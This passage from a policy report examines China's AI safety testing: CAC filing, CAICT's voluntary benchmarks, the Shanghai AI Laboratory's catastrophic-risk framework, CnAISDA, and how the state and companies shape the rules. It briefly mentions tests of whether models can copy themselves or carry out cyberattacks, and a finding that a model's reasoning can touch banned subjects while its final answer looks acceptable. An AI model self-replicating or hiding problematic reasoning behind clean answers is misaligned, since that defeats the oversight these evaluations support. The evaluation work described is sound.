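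The workload may also limit how strict the CAC can be. One lawyer said the agency was struggling to keep up with filings and was considering limiting full reviews to high-risk models. In August 2024 the head of the CAC promised to improve the process and reduce companies' costs. By November 2025 the algorithm register had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations, about 88% of them for generative AI. If registration was usually enough, as Bit Wise's sources suggested, most of these would not have needed the full procedure, but even a small share would mean hundreds of models to test.

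### What people in the system say

Researchers from the Asia Society, an American organisation, attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 and described their conversations there in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Graylin found that the leading Chinese developers generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, not a research priority of their own. These developers follow the government's rules, which they already find burdensome. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information.

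If developers mostly run the tests that the government requires, the gaps in the national standard matter more. A company that tests only to comply would miss a danger that the CAC never asked about, which it might have found if it had its own programme of weapons tests. There are exceptions. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek has tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results.

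Several people at the conference blamed American limits on chip exports, arguing that a company short of computing power will test less thoroughly. This is plausible, because thorough tests of an AI agent can use a lot of computing power. But Chinese companies also want the export limits lifted for commercial reasons, and the national standard's tests need only a few thousand answers, which any company able to train a large model has enough computing power to generate.

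Graylin does not say how many people he spoke to, and conference guests are not a representative sample. There appears to be no academic interview study of Chinese regulators or of companies' experience of filing. Ren and colleagues interviewed people about red teaming in China but did not focus on filing or regulators. Pi and colleagues suggest interviews as future work, because public documents can't show how officials check companies' submissions or whether they have enough staff to do so.

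### CAICT's voluntary tests

Companies can also submit their models to testers who are close to the state but do not decide on filings. The most active is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute that launched an AI safety benchmark in April 2024. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reports that CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The tests cover much more than chatbots' answers, including the safety of AI smartphones and model development platforms.

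In July 2025 CAICT published an assessment of 15 models that write computer code. Nine were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", the safest category. Zhang and colleagues note that CAICT was concerned partly with how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete code for an attack. This concern is much closer to the British institute's work on hacking than anything in the national standard's list of 31 risks is.

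CAICT has also worked with companies. In a joint test with Ant Group, a financial technology firm, it found that 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories. Checking only the final answers could miss this, because the model might reason about a banned subject and then give an acceptable reply.

CAICT recruits companies for its tests through the China AI Industry Alliance, a state-backed association. Companies have several likely reasons to take part. In December 2024, 17 of them, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under the alliance, promising to assess models before release and to use red teaming. Joining CAICT's tests is an easy way to show that those promises were sincere. A certificate may also reassure customers, and companies risk little embarrassment because CAICT has reported most results anonymously. These motives are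 inferred from the arrangement, since no one has surveyed companies about why they join.

Anonymity probably encourages more companies to take part, but it makes the results less useful to everyone else. A business choosing between two coding models learns from such a report that some Chinese models are risky, but not which ones to avoid. The certificate also doesn't replace filing, so a company that does well in CAICT's tests still needs the CAC's acceptance before it can launch a public service.

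CAICT has one advantage over testers in Britain and the United States because DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu have all released models that anyone can download. Outside testers can study these models closely without the developer's permission, but only after release.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety association

Triolo, another contributor to the Asia Society report, considers the Shanghai AI Laboratory the most technically capable tester in China. The lab trains its own large models, so its staff know how to examine a model's internals and how training changes its behaviour. Its platform, OpenCompass, runs hundreds of benchmarks on Chinese and foreign models.

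The laboratory also works on risks beyond content. In July 2025 it published a framework for catastrophic risks with Concordia AI, a social enterprise. The framework sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for more protection, and "red lines", which can lead to restrictions on a model's development or release. A model crosses one red line if it makes harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. The framework resembles American developers' safety policies, but the laboratory wrote it as an example for other companies, over which it has no power.

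Triolo points out that the laboratory develops models, has government support, runs a commercial business and may also test its competitors' products. Alibaba would have good reason to hesitate before showing an unreleased model to a rival developer. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand early access by law, or that its findings automatically affect the CAC's decisions.

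The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the British institute, doesn't test models. It launched in February 2025 at a summit in Paris. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) used dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese documents and media reports to explain what it does. Their study is the closest thing to an interview study of China's safety institutions, although the interviews were more about the association's origins and role than about testing.

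Singer and colleagues found that CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. It is a network of existing bodies, including CAICT and Tsinghua University, so the government did not have to choose one of them to lead. Its leaders say the government supports them, which the researchers consider credible, though the exact relationship is unclear. The researchers suspect that the government backed it mostly to gain a voice abroad, while some experts involved are seriously worried about catastrophic risks.

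By July 2026 Triolo thought that foreigners had been wrong to look for a single Chinese safety institute, because several organisations now shared the work. Shanghai was building the tools for testing, while institutes in Beijing worked on which risks to test for. No public evidence shows that anyone in the network routinely tests the most advanced Chinese models for catastrophic risks before release, though this division of labour could be efficient. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who helped draft the national standard, said in an interview quoted by ChinAI that China's regulation of frontier AI relies mainly on researchers to act ethically and report problems to the government, and does not require regular red teaming.

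### Control from the top

Many foreign analysts say the Communist Party decides Chinese AI policy and companies carry it out. The filing process is good evidence for this view, since the CAC can keep any chatbot from the public and the first risk listed in the national standard is incitement to overthrow the socialist system. These requirements affect the models themselves, and the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, notes that a model's political controls can survive when a developer abroad trains it further for local use.

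The timing of policy also seems to depend on the leadership. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the party promotes growth when it thinks China is technologically weak and tightens ideological control when it feels strong. If so, the leadership may ease rules for companies because it wants faster development, whether or not they ask.

Two academic studies argue that this picture is too simple. Chen and Xu's *State, society, and market* uses case studies of content rules and the protection of minors to show that companies and social norms also shape how China governs AI. According to Northeastern University (2026), where Chen works, companies moderate their own content partly to keep customers. Chen calls the idea that China's controls depend on authoritarian government a "stereotypical narrative". Digital Watch's *Study says China AI governance not purely state-driven* names ByteDance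 and DeepSeek among the companies that help shape safeguards through self-regulation and commercial strategy.

It is hard to tell why Chinese companies regulate themselves, because the law already bans much of the content they block. A company whose chatbot refuses to produce pornography may be obeying the CAC, trying to please parents, or both. Commercial motives would be a more convincing explanation for safeguards that go further than the rules, or that a company keeps when it sells the product abroad.

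*Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) examines the state as an investor, a regulator and a buyer. It draws on company constitutions, procurement contracts and policy documents, with case studies of firms such as Baidu, Tencent and Huawei. The state usually holds minority stakes in private AI companies. It can influence strategy through board seats and special shares but leaves daily management to the firm. In regulation, the central government sets the goals, and local governments use subsidies and selective oversight more than punishment to encourage companies to meet them. Cheng and Lim acknowledge that public documents can't reveal every way the state exerts influence, and pressure applied in private is the kind most likely to be missing.

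Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers a local incentive for filing, of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. This shows that local governments have some freedom in how they carry out national policy. But the money rewards companies for meeting requirements that the central government approved, so it is much weaker evidence that Shenzhen has any say over what the tests contain.

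### Where companies have influenced the rules

Other cases show more clearly how outsiders have influenced the rules themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes how technology companies persuaded regulators to replace the alarming word "deepfakes" with "deep synthesis". The public has also influenced the rules. In 2020 a magazine article about how algorithms pushed delivery workers into danger caused an outcry, and within a year regulators had written provisions on how algorithms may schedule work.

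The rules on generative AI became milder between the draft of April 2023 and the final version that July. The draft would have required training data and answers to be "true and accurate", and would have given companies three months to correct a model that produced banned content. Zhang (2023) attributes the final rules to the government's own wish to encourage the industry. Unless someone can show which objections to the draft officials accepted, the change could reflect either those objections or the government's own wish.

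Companies also helped to write the national standard. Of the 41 organisations listed as drafters, 23 are companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud. They worked alongside universities and state bodies such as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Companies that had to pass the tests could thus comment on the sample sizes and pass marks. The list does not show who proposed what, so it is not evidence of regulatory capture.

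Companies can also disagree openly with the government. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* discusses companies' resistance to proposed rules on chatbots that act as friends or partners, and says that pushing back against the government is "just part of the job" for a compliance manager in China.

The evidence is strongest that companies influence wording, technical detail and the cost of compliance, and that officials at the top choose the political subjects and can stop a launch. No company is known to have got a political risk removed from the tests. Successive drafts of the standard, published with companies' comments, would show how far their influence goes, but the standards body has been publishing less.
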